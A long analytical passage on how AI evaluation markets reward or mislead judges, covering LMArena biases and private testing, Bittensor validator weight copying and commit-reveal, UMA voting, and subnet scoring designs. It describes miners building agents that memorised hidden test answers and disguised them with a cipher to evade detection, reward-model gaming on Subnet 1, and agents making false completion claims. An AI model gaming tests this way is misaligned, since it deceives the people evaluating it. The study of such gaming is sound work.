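Long answers also do well. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison of ten models, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Some voters may not have read both answers, some may have been unable to judge them, and others may have correctly found the longer one more complete. Miroyan and colleagues found that length mattered less than half as much for simple factual questions as for questions overall. Voters may rely less on length when they can recognize the right answer, or they may just want short answers to short questions.

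The most detailed study of style is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analyzed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It compared answers' formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure, allowing for each model's overall popularity. Answers with a typical lead in bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and those with a typical lead in variety of vocabulary had 16.8% higher odds. Between evenly matched models, these leads would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6% and 53.9%, respectively.

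Small effects can add up when models differ consistently in style. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. But comparing the adjusted ranking with outside tests of ability didn't show that it was more accurate. Similarly, in *RSI Arena*, adjusting for style narrowed the spread between the models from 365 points to 208 but barely changed the correlation with benchmark results, which went from 0.73 to 0.72.

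Good answers are often longer and better organized than bad ones, so adjusting for style may remove useful information along with bias. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. An operator can correct for bold text without knowing which answers are right, but needs that knowledge to tell whether the correction helped.

More knowledgeable or more careful voters may rely less on appearances. *SciArena* (2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature, where the coefficient for length was 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.33 on Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) later analyzed SciArena's votes and found that a typical lead in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while more varied citations raised it by 1.8 points. But the arenas differ in their questions as well as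 their voters, so the comparison can't separate the effects of skill and effort.

### Private tests and selective disclosure

A developer can also improve a model's rating by choosing which results the public sees. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test several unnamed versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

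Part of the advantage is luck. A rating based on 1,000 votes against evenly matched rivals has a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 versions are equally good, the luckiest will on average score about 22 points above its true level, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

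LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error for those two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can discard the lower score benefits from noise. LMArena's stronger reply is that this benefit disappears as new votes come in after release. It estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

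Singh and colleagues report larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points in the versions' scores, and a gain of 100 points from 10 requires about 65. With thousands of votes per version, only real differences between the versions could produce that much spread.

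Versions of a model can differ in real ways. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, and the versions scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena sees helping developers find their best model as a benefit of private testing. The disagreement is about whether the version voters like best is the best one.

Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, where it reached second place on the leaderboard. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes that version's answers as longer, more engaging and full of emojis, and the public version as more concise. The public version did significantly worse on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was "customized",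 and that LMArena would update its own policies.

In this case, the voters' preferences were probably genuine, but the public didn't know that the model on the leaderboard wasn't the one they could use. It is harder to say whether the voters also lacked skill, because a vote doesn't show whether the more engaging answer was correct. Controlled experiments, in which researchers know the right answers, can test voters' skill directly.

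Developers can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, compared with about 30% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and is judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. The experiment still suggests that training can raise a model's scores from a particular judge without making the model much better in general.

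### What Arena changed

Arena has adopted some of the critics' proposals. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model collects enough votes after release, which removes most of the benefit of luck. It also keeps a public list of retired models. But its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time.

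Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several measures against careless or uninformative votes. In July 2025, Arena strengthened a filter that limits repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and another that removes conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to. In September, it started excluding users whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been using, and it now estimates and corrects for both biases.

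As with peer prediction, such corrections work for habits the operator can identify, but they don't help voters recognize a subtle error. Arena also introduced a leaderboard in November 2025 for the hardest 5.5% of prompts, which separates strong models more clearly. But voters are also most likely to be outmatched on hard prompts, unless the people who write them are experts.

The operator's incentives have also changed. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that by June 2026 Arena's revenue from selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies had reached $100 million a year. Some of the producers on the leaderboard are therefore customers of the company that ranks them. This gives Arena a reason to favor them and a reason to protect its reputation for fairness. Nothing in the published disputes shows that a customer has bought a better rank.

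In June 2026, Arena also launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks. Instead of votes, it uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. A person who needs a working file has more reason to examine it than a casual voter has to examine an answer. In October, Arena added an index of unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished a task.

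These measures can also be flawed. Agent Arena's steerability score originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. This gave models more chances to score when they made more mistakes, and gave no credit to a model that got everything right the first time. In September 2026, Arena changed the rule to count every turn it could judge.

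## Bittensor's validators: how they are paid and why some copied

Bittensor's validators gain by agreeing with the majority, unlike visitors to Arena. Bittensor pays them under a rule called Yuma Consensus, which it applies on every subnet, whatever the miners there produce. The rule's designers mainly wanted to stop groups of validators from giving high scores to their own miners. The rule makes such collusion less profitable, but it also made copying other validators' scores more profitable than judging the work.

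### From scores to payments

Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners. Once per epoch, usually every 72 minutes, the blockchain combines the scores using formulas from Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*. Suppose a subnet has two miners, A and B, and three validators, X, Y and Z.

| Validator | Stake | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Y | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
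| Z | 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The blockchain first calculates a consensus score for each miner, which is the highest score supported by validators who together hold at least half of the stake. A validator counts as supporting any score up to the one it gave. Only X, with 40% of the stake, supports 0.9 for A. X and Y together hold 70% and both support 0.6, so the consensus for A is 0.6. The consensus for B is 0.4, which Y and Z support with 60% of the stake.

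The next step, *clipping*, lowers every score above the consensus to the consensus. X's 0.9 for A becomes 0.6, and Z's 0.5 for B becomes 0.4. Scores below the consensus stay the same. The blockchain then multiplies each resulting score by the validator's stake and adds the results, which gives 0.57 for A and 0.28 for B. A therefore receives 67% of the miners' pay and B receives 33%.

Validators earn their pay, called dividends, through *bonds*, which work like shares in the miners. A validator's bond with a miner is the fraction of the miner's total that the validator contributed. X contributed 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 of A's 0.57, so its bond with A is 42%. Its bond with B is 14%. To get X's share of the dividends, multiply each bond by that miner's share of the pay and add the results, which gives 0.42 × 0.67 + 0.14 × 0.33 = 0.33.

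In practice, bonds change gradually. Bittensor's *bonds_moving_avg* gives a default of 10% per epoch, so after ten epochs (12 hours) a bond has moved about two thirds of the way to its new value. Once the bonds have settled, the miners' totals cancel out of the calculation, and each validator's dividend is proportional to

stake × sum of its clipped scores.

Bittensor calls this sum *validator trust*.

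| Validator | Clipped scores | Validator trust | Share of stake | Share of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.7 | 40% | 32.9% |
| Y | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.0 | 30% | 35.3% |
| Z | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.9 | 30% | 31.8% |

Y is in the middle on both miners and loses nothing. X is the outlier and earns less than Y despite having more stake.

None of these steps uses ground truth. Even if X were the only validator who understood the work, and A really deserved 0.9, X would earn more by posting 0.6 and 0.4, which would raise its share of the dividends from 32.9% to 41.2%. If X held 51% of the stake, its scores would become the consensus, and Y and Z would lose money for disagreeing, whoever was right.

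### Protection against collusion

Clipping stops a minority from inflating its own miners' scores. Bittensor also penalizes the validators who try, by calculating their bonds from the clipped scores. The size of this *bonds penalty* is adjustable. With no penalty, X, Y and Z would receive 39.2%, 30.2% and 30.5% of the dividends, almost exactly in proportion to their stakes.

Bittensor acknowledges that the full penalty may be undesirable because it also affects honest validators who have examined only some miners or who favor a promising newcomer. The full penalty is still the default. According to Bittensor's *Hyperparameters*, a subnet's owner can change the penalty, but only the network's central administration can change the share of stake needed for consensus, which is normally one half.

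Bittensor tested the protection in simulations with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. An honest group held 60% of the stake, and a colluding group held the rest and could give its own miners any scores. When validators' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40% of the average score, the honest group had to do 73% of the useful work to avoid losing its majority over time with the full penalty, and 78% with no penalty.

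The protection was stronger when validators agreed. The honest group needed to do only 60% of the work if scores didn't vary, and 67% if their standard deviation was 20%. Bittensor says the standard deviation in real subnets is usually between 20% and 40%. When it is 40%, a group with 40% of the stake can eventually take control if it does about 30% of the useful work. Judges who find the work hard to assess will probably disagree more, so unskilled judges can also make a subnet easier to capture.

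### Why copying paid

Scores on the blockchain were public, so a validator could wait for the others to post, calculate the consensus and submit it as its own. In the example, a newcomer with a very small stake who posted 0.6 and 0.4 would earn as much per token as Y, which is 11% more than Z and 43% more than X.

Copying works even better with many miners. An honest validator will score some miners above the consensus and others below it, while a copier can match the consensus on almost all of them. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* confirms that many large validators copied this way and earned higher returns than any single honest validator. They also saved the cost of evaluating the miners.

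In a working paper from May 2024, Opentensor proved that a validator maximizes its dividend for a single round by matching the consensus. Raising a miner's score up to the consensus increases the validator's bond with that miner, but raising it further adds nothing because clipping removes the excess. The proof assumes the full bonds penalty and treats the miners' pay as fixed. The formula for settled bonds leads to the same conclusion without assuming fixed pay, as long as the validator is too small to move the consensus.

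Some validators may have copied because they couldn't get the information they needed to judge. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that miners on some subnets ignored requests from validators with little stake. A new validator needed good returns to attract stake from other token holders, but couldn't evaluate the miners properly until it had that stake. Copying let it earn those returns without evaluating the miners itself. A larger reward for careful judging would not have helped such a validator, because the miners would still have ignored it.

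Copying also affects miners' scores. If copiers hold more than half of the stake and repost the last consensus, the consensus cannot change. If they hold 40%, a miner's score can rise only when validators with five sixths of the remaining stake, or half of the total, support a higher one.

Copiers who follow fresh scores leave the decision to the few validators who do the work. If working validators hold only 20% of the total stake, one of them with just over 10% of the total can set every score. Mentat Minds warned in a commentary that copying makes it easier for a single validator with unusual scores to skew the consensus. It also criticized campaigns to shame copiers, arguing that an open network should make bad behavior unprofitable instead of relying on good intentions.

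Copiers are difficult to identify. Opentensor gives the example of two validators whose scores rise and fall in a repeating pattern, so that each looks like a delayed copy of the other. An honest validator with a slow connection may also post the same scores as others a little later. If the network punished anyone whose scores had appeared before, a validator could briefly post many different sets of scores to make everyone else look like a copier.

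### Hiding the scores

Opentensor therefore proposed making copying unprofitable instead of trying to detect it. Under *commit-reveal*, a validator first posts a code calculated from its scores and a random number. Nobody can work out the scores from the code. After a delay, the validator publishes the scores and the random number, and the blockchain checks that they produce the same code. Without the random number, unchanged scores would produce the same code every time, so a copier could recognize them.

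Copiers then have only old scores to copy, and they lose money only if the scores have changed since. Suppose miners A and B swap places once a day, so that the consensus score of each alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, with one high when the other is low. A copier with outdated scores has a validator trust of 0.8 instead of 1. If scores stay hidden for one epoch, the copier is out of date for one of the day's 20 epochs, and its average trust is 0.99.

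An honest validator who differs slightly from the others, as Z does, has a trust of only 0.9. To make the copier earn less than that, the network would have to hide the scores for more than ten epochs, or 12 hours. (This ignores the gradual adjustment of bonds.)

Opentensor's proof that honest judging beats copying assumes a more favorable case, in which miners' performance switches between two states at random every round. A copier is then wrong half the time, and honest judging is more profitable if evaluating the miners costs less than the copier's average loss. The proof covers one round and shows only that such conditions can exist, not that they are common.

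To test commit-reveal, Opentensor simulated a copier with 5% of the stake on each of 30 subnets, using real scores from about two days in May 2024. The copier always posted the latest consensus it could see. Opentensor compared the copier's dividend per token with the median validator's as it increased the reveal delay to as much as 25 hours.

| Delay before scores become public | Subnets where this delay or a shorter one made the copier earn less than the median validator |
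|---|---|
| 1 epoch (1.2 hours) | 5 of 30 |
| 5 epochs (6 hours) | 8 of 30 |
| 9 epochs (10.8 hours) | 14 of 30 |
| 13 epochs (15.6 hours) | 18 of 30 |
| 21 epochs (25.2 hours) | 20 of 30 |

On the other ten subnets, the copier earned at least as much as the median validator at every delay tested. The results for the longest delays are the least certain, because a 25-hour delay takes up more than half of the two days of data.

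A copier may keep copying even if it earns less than the median validator. Its alternatives are to evaluate miners itself, which costs money, or to delegate its tokens to another validator, who would keep an 18% commission by default. Copying is worse than delegating only if the copier earns less than 82% as much per token as the other validator. That didn't happen on any of the 30 subnets. Even on five subnets where commit-reveal worked well, the copier earned about 95% as much as the median validator. Opentensor concluded that copiers would probably remain.

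A poster by Liu, Yu and Steeves, *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, reports that with delays of up to 18 hours, the copier's return relative to the median validator fell by between 0% and 11%, depending on the subnet.

Copying tended to be most profitable where validators' scores were furthest from the consensus, because under the payment rule a copier gains most when honest validators disagree. This is a disadvantage for tasks that are subjective or hard to judge, where honest scores are likely to vary most.

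Long delays can also harm new miners. A subnet has a limited number of places and removes miners with low scores, but gives newcomers a grace period. On two subnets in the simulation, the delay needed to make copying less profitable than the median was 6,840 blocks, but the grace period was only 5,000, so a good new miner could have lost its place before its first scores counted. Opentensor advised owners to lengthen the grace period along with the delay.

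### Verifiable tasks, other tasks and occasional tests

Opentensor recommended commit-reveal for verifiable tasks, such as weather forecasts. For tasks without ground truth, such as generating images or summarizing text, it recommended peer prediction, using the rules of Miller and colleagues and of Shnayder and colleagues. It noted that, unlike in the situations those rules were designed for, the same validators meet round after round and divide a fixed pot worth millions of dollars a month.

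Bittensor's published formulas still pay validators for closeness to the stake-weighted median, and commit-reveal, which hides their scores, is available on every kind of subnet. Even for weather forecasts, commit-reveal relies on honest validators to agree because they have seen the same weather, and doesn't itself compare their scores with the actual weather.

In the May 2024 paper, Opentensor suggested occasionally testing validators against ground truth. Like gold questions, the tests would penalize validators who scored known outputs wrongly. Opentensor intended them to catch validators, miners and subnet owners who collude.

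Such tests could also help X in the earlier example, who would pass a test that the majority failed. Commit-reveal does not help a validator who is right when the others are wrong. But the tests could cover only work that the operator can assess. Opentensor left the idea for future work, and the settings that Bittensor now offers subnet owners do not include it.

### A second penalty for copiers

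In July 2024, Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* proposed an addition called *liquid alpha*, which varies alpha, the speed at which bonds adjust, from miner to miner. Bonds grow faster for miners whose consensus score is still low, so a validator who spots an improving miner early can build a large bond before the copiers see the new scores.

Opentensor tested this in a small simulation with an honest validator, a copier who was five rounds late, and a much larger honest validator who effectively set the consensus. When one miner's score jumped by 0.5, liquid alpha lowered the copier's share of dividends in round five from 0.0071 to 0.0053, a drop of about 25%, although the paper reports 33%. When the score rose by 0.1, the drop was 6%, and from round eight onward liquid alpha helped the copier.

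The paper also gives results for eight real subnets where commit-reveal or liquid alpha could make copying less profitable. Liquid alpha shortened the necessary delay on all eight by two to eight epochs, in one case from 15 epochs to seven. But the paper leaves out subnets where neither measure was enough. It also assumes that bonds normally move 90% of the way to their new value each epoch, while Bittensor's documentation now gives 10% as the default, so the effects may be different today.

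### What Bittensor has adopted

Commit-reveal is now part of the network. In earlier versions, validators had to reveal their own scores, so a validator could wait until others had revealed theirs and then keep its own scores hidden if they were far from the consensus. Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes how version 4 closed this loophole by encrypting the scores so that nobody, including the validator who submitted them, can read them before a set time. The key comes from Drand, an independent network that publishes random numbers on a schedule, and the blockchain then decrypts the scores automatically.

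Bittensor's documents conflict on whether commit-reveal is on by default. The guide to the feature says it is off, while *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* says it is on for new subnets. The second is more likely to be current, because TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reported in 2025 that commit-reveal was about to become the default.

According to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period*, owners can hide scores for one to 100 epochs, with a default of one. In Opentensor's simulation, a one-epoch delay made the copier earn less than the median validator on only five of 30 subnets. Both the subnets and the payment rule have changed since then, so the number may differ today. Bittensor warns that if miners' rankings hardly change, old scores remain accurate and nothing can prevent copying. It advises owners to require miners to keep improving.

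That advice suits contests to build a better model or a faster program. It is harder to follow for tasks such as storing files or answering routine questions, where good work looks much the same from month to month. An owner could change the task more often to make copying harder, but that would also mean more work for honest validators.

Liquid alpha is an optional setting that changes how fast a validator's bonds move toward their new value. In the current version, which Bittensor's *liquid_alpha_enabled* describes, the speed depends on how far the validator's score is from the consensus. By default, bonds move 70% to 90% of the way each epoch with liquid alpha on, and 10% with it off. The setting works only on subnets that use Yuma Consensus 3, the third version of the payment rule.

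Bittensor introduced that version partly to fix a fault in how bonds passed between validators. Under the second version, bonds with a miner could freeze when the validators scoring that miner held less than half of the stake. Validators who had stopped evaluating the miner could then keep their bonds for months and collect dividends if it became popular again, while those evaluating it received very little.

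The third version is also meant to reward validators who recognize a good miner before the majority does. But if the full bonds penalty still works as in the published formula, the only validator to score a miner gets no new bond with it, because the consensus for that miner is zero and clipping removes the whole score. Owners who want to reward early recognition may therefore have to lower the penalty, which weakens the protection against collusion.

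TrustedStake, a company that invests customers' tokens with validators, said in 2025 that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators had become "negligible". The company was describing its own market, and TAO Daily's report of the claim includes no supporting data. Even if the claim is accurate, validators still have an incentive to copy, because copying saves them the cost of judging.

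### Who controls the consensus

Yuma Consensus relies on honest validators holding most of the stake, so the number of people who control the stake matters. The most detailed evidence comes from Lui and Sun's *Bittensor Protocol*, which uses 6.66 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering about 121,600 wallets on 64 subnets.

On the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could have formed a majority. These figures include miners, who can earn without holding much stake, and probably many wallets that were active only briefly, since a subnet has a limited number of places at any one time. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about 66% of the stake on the median subnet. That is still a high concentration, but it only shows who could control the scores and is not evidence that anyone abused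 this power.

Lui and Sun also found that stake correlated with pay at 0.80 to 0.95 for validators and 0.50 to 0.80 for miners. Miners' "trust", which Lui and Sun used as their measure of performance, correlated with pay at only 0.10 to 0.30. They concluded that the network rewarded stake much more than quality.

The payment rule would produce the result for validators even if it worked perfectly, since dividends are proportional to stake. The result for miners is more surprising, because a miner's own stake does not appear in the formula for its pay. Lui and Sun interpret the correlation as stake driving earnings, but it could also arise because successful miners leave more of their earnings staked.

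Miners' trust is a poor measure of quality. It is the share of a miner's total score that remains after clipping, so it measures whether validators agree about the miner. In the earlier example, A's trust is 0.57/0.69, or 83%, and B's is 0.28/0.31, or 90%. B's trust is higher even though every validator except Z scored it below A and it earns half as much. A miner that every validator gave the same low score would have a trust of 100%. The weak correlation between trust and pay is therefore poor evidence of whether good miners earned more.

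Lui and Sun suggest discouraging copying by paying validators more for high validator trust. But copiers have the highest validator trust, so this would probably reward them. Another proposal is to cap the stake counted from each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their calculations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder might get around the cap by splitting its tokens among several wallets.

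Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, which may have an interest in how Bittensor compares. But their data come from public records, so others can check the calculations.

The records end on February 12, 2025, the day before a major change to the network. Before the change, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among the subnets. Now each subnet has its own token, and the division depends on how people stake their tokens across subnets. This could have spread control more widely or concentrated it in a different group.

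Data from after the change are less detailed. FlowSniper Research's *The Subnet Hierarchy* (2026) compared 25 large validators on 128 subnets over 365 days and found that four of them performed best on 91% of the subnets. One validator was the best on 66 subnets and another on 30. FlowSniper Research concludes that good validators are good everywhere. But the system pays for agreement, so good performance could come from judging the work well or from predicting the consensus well. The figures also count wins, not stake, so they can't show whether control has become more or less concentrated since Lui and Sun's study.

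### When the voters can see the facts

Paying judges for agreement can cause trouble even when judging takes no special skill. UMA is an *oracle*, a service that reports real-world events to blockchain programs. When traders on the betting site Polymarket dispute the outcome of a bet, holders of UMA's token vote on it. Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards, and the others lose a little of their stake.

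In March 2025, UMA's voters decided that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump, although the two governments had not signed one. Polymarket said the result contradicted its own guidance but refused to refund users. Critics accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. In July, the voters decided that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had not worn a suit, although many news outlets had called his outfit at a June event a suit.

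The voters could read the same news as everyone else, so they were not at a disadvantage. Some of the disagreement was about definitions, such as what counts as a suit or an agreement. But a voter who expected the large holders to choose the wrong answer also had a financial reason to choose it. UMA already keeps votes sealed until voting ends, so voters cannot copy one another's ballots. They can still discuss a dispute beforehand and guess how the largest holders will vote.

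## Bittensor's miners: gamed scores and checks that held

Honest, independent validators will still pay for bad work if they all use a test that miners can game. This happened on ORO, a Bittensor subnet that pays miners to build AI agents that shop online. Miners upload their agents' code, and validators test the agents on invented shopping requests, such as finding a red wireless speaker for under $50. The miner with the best agent earns the reward.

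### Shopping agents that did no shopping

Schilbe reports in *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* that agents that did no shopping dominated ORO's leaderboard within weeks. The shopping requests were public, so miners worked out the right products in advance and stored them in their agents' code. These agents scored above 90%, and their recorded reasoning consisted of single words such as "Processing."

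The validators ran the tests and could tell right answers from wrong ones, but miners could recognize every test. No penalty deters faking when miners know which requests are tests.

ORO first tried to detect the stored answers. The earliest cheats left these in plain text, but as detection improved, some miners disguised the product numbers with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed number of places. Others planted keywords from the requests in their agents' prompts to steer the agents to the right products. ORO now scans uploads for disguised numbers, resubmitted code and planted keywords. Schilbe concedes that determined cheats will always adapt faster than detection.

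ORO therefore now has agents qualify on the public requests and then race on hidden ones, which cover the same kinds of task with different products and conditions. ORO bases each qualifying score on the previous winner's result, so it rises as agents improve. For example, a winning score of 55% sets the next qualifying score at 50%.

Miners can still pass the qualifying round with stored answers, so the hidden requests have to expose those who do. ORO needs new hidden requests for each daily race because miners can study the old ones. Someone also has to keep the new requests secret, and Schilbe warns that validators can collude with miners.

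Luck also matters a lot in small races. Schilbe's example has 30 hidden requests. If ten equally good agents each have a 50% chance of completing any request, the luckiest will complete about 64% on average and take the whole reward.

ORO also has a language model read each agent's recorded steps and lower the score if the reasoning looks minimal or fake. Schilbe expects this to catch a memorizing agent that gets through the race. It is probably a weaker defense than the hidden requests, because the agent writes the record and a miner could program it to invent a plausible product comparison to justify a stored answer.

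Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that did well on the public requests also did well on the hidden ones, and that ORO caught agents that were memorizing and removed them mid-race. He gives no scores or counts, and three races are too few to show how miners will adapt.

Operators choose which failures to describe, usually once they have a solution to advertise. ORO's admission that cheats led its leaderboard is credible because it is embarrassing, but its claim that the new design works deserves more caution. Operators also can't report exploits they haven't noticed, so accounts like this can't show how common gaming is.

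Some validators press subnet owners to disclose exploits. Crucible Labs, which runs a validator, expects the owner of an exploited subnet to stop new miners from registering, so that they can't profit from the exploit. It also asks for a written explanation of what went wrong and how the owner will fix it. If the owner doesn't pause registration, Crucible Labs will probably withdraw support from the subnet.

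### Subnet 1's search for a score

Judging was harder on Subnet 1, the text-generation subnet, because most prompts had no single right answer. At one point while the subnet used reward models, its scoring formula weighted OpenAssistant's reward model at 0.6 and a second model at 0.4, with further factors for diversity, relevance and unsafe content.

One miner sampled a thousand of the validators' prompts from public logs and collected ready-made models of about six billion parameters, looking for ones that the reward model already scored highly. The miner found that the reward model favored a particular tone and wording, so some models scored higher without giving better answers. The validators were diligent, but they lacked the skill to tell better answers from answers in the favored style.

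Opentensor released the reference-answer design in January 2024. Its tasks included answering questions, summarizing, debugging code and solving mathematics problems. In July 2024, Macrocosmos added more questions from real users. In October, it admitted that the tasks were not working well, and over the following months it added ways to combine miners' answers and to reason in several steps.

In March 2025, it changed the scoring again because, according to Macrocosmos' *SN1, Apex*, complex scoring methods are more likely to be exploited. The new scoring replaced the formula with a guessing game, which *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks* (Quinque, Brady and Cruz, 2026) describes in detail.

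In each round, either a validator or a miner answers a prompt, with equal probability. Other miners then guess which of the two wrote the answer. If seven out of ten guessers are right, each of the seven earns 0.1 points and the author earns the remaining 0.3. If the author is a validator, the network destroys its points. Miners therefore earn more by writing answers that pass for a validator's and by spotting other miners' answers.

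Validators get more time to answer, so imitating them should usually improve a miner's work. But the game rewards miners for resembling validators, so a miner whose answer is better than a validator's will lose points if the guessers can see the difference. Guessers can also rely on superficial features. If validators' answers always ended with a list of sources, miners would learn to add one, and nobody would have to check whether the sources supported the answer.

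The published results don't show how well this worked. Macrocosmos reports that guessers beat answering miners by a wide margin, but also that the similarity between miners' and validators' answers rose to near parity. These can both be true if the answers have similar content but differ in some way that guessers can detect. Neither result shows whether the answers were correct.

Quinque and colleagues calculate that, with 256 miners and 100 guessers per answer, miners' points would correlate above 0.9 with their skill once each miner had written one answer. "Skill" here means skill at the guessing game, so the result doesn't show that the game finds the best answers.

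Miners could collude by telling one another which answers they wrote. If a fifth of the miners do this and none of them wrote a particular answer, the chance that a validator wrote it rises from 50% to 56%. Quinque and colleagues argue that such a group would fall apart because miners outside it earn even more than its members, though they also find that members earn more than they would if nobody colluded. If one person ran all the colluding accounts, that person would keep the gain and no member would leave. The gain may be small, since a member whose own guesses are right more than 56% of the time has no reason to change them.

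The game is better suited to tasks where a correct guess is itself useful to the buyer. Quinque and colleagues describe a version on Subnet 34, where some miners generate synthetic images and videos and others build detectors for them. Buyers there want to know whether a picture is synthetic, whereas buyers on Subnet 1 want a good answer and have little use for knowing who wrote it.

After three years of trying to grade open-ended answers, Subnet 1 now mostly avoids them. Macrocosmos has moved it to contests that don't require anyone to judge text. Macrocosmos' *Subnet 1 Apex* describes running submissions on identical inputs with identical resource limits, so that anyone who repeats the test gets the same score. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it doesn't solve the problem of grading open-ended answers, which the earlier designs addressed.

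### Gauntlet: paying for better predictions

Subnet 3, then called Templar, had a more direct measure of quality. Its miners trained a language model together over the internet. In each round, every miner trained its own copy of the model on some text and submitted an *update*, a set of proposed changes to the model's parameters. The system then combined the best updates, and every miner applied the result to its copy.

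Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how validators scored these updates with a system called Gauntlet. It uses the model's *loss*, which measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of a text. The text itself provides ground truth, because it contains the right continuation. A miner's score is

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

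Here θ is the current model's parameters, Δ is the miner's update, D is a random sample of training text, L is the loss and β sets how far the validator moves the model in the proposed direction. If the loss is 3.000 before the update and 2.998 after it, the miner scores 0.002. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

The validator only has to run the model on a small sample of text before and after the miner's update. It doesn't have to repeat the training or know how the miner did it. Miners are therefore free to process more text or find better settings, and they earn more if this improves the update. A check that the miner had followed fixed steps wouldn't reward that improvement.

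#### Catching copied updates

Miners can see one another's updates, so a lazy miner could copy a good one and get a good LossScore. Gauntlet counters this by assigning each miner its own text to train on in each round. The validator computes the LossScore twice, once on the miner's assigned text and once on random text. An honest miner's update should usually help more on the assigned text, because the miner has just trained on it, whereas a copied update has no such advantage.

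The validator records +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less, and keeps a running average, μ. If an honest miner passes this comparison 80% of the time, its μ settles around 0.6. A copier should pass about half the time, so its μ settles around zero. The validator multiplies the miner's quality rating by μ, so the copier's score ends up near zero even if the copied update was excellent.

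#### Ranking miners over time

LossScores vary a lot from round to round even when a miner does nothing differently, so the quality rating uses them only indirectly. In each round, the validator ranks the miners it tests and updates their long-term ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. An unusually easy or hard round then matters less, because every miner in the ranking faced the same conditions.

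In Gauntlet's first large run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, validators could test only five miners per round. The system combined updates from the 15 highest-scoring miners, so at least ten of those updates each round had not gone through the main test. With 25 active miners, each would face the test in a fifth of the rounds on average and would have an 11% chance of avoiding it for ten rounds in a row. Gauntlet therefore relies heavily on a miner's reputation between tests.

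Checks that need less computation cover more miners. Validators penalize updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format. Miners also submit a few of their model's parameters, which validators use to check whether the miner's copy is more than about three steps out of line with their own. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it by about 76%. Validators always run these checks on the top 15 miners, and the system can quickly replace one that fails.

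Miners' copies of the model have to stay synchronized for the scores to be very useful. In an earlier version, the copies could drift apart, and Lidin and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a low score came from a bad update or from differences between the copies.

#### Squaring the rewards

To calculate payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from every miner's score and squares the results. A miner whose score is 2 above the lowest earns four times as much as one whose score is 1 above it. The network then uses Yuma Consensus to combine the payments that different validators propose.

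The squaring is meant to encourage a miner with ten graphics processors to pool them and produce one excellent update instead of ten mediocre ones. Ten accounts with a lead of 1 each earn 10 units in total, and one account with a lead of 3 earns 9, so pooling earns more only if it raises the lead above about 3.2, the square root of 10.

#### How well the first run worked

The finished model scored within half a percentage point of a conventionally trained model on three standard tests. It learned faster in the first half of training, which Lidin and colleagues take as a sign that miners processed extra text or improved their settings. They estimate that the miners used 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 120 billion for the conventional model. The incentive may therefore have led miners to do more work without making them more efficient.

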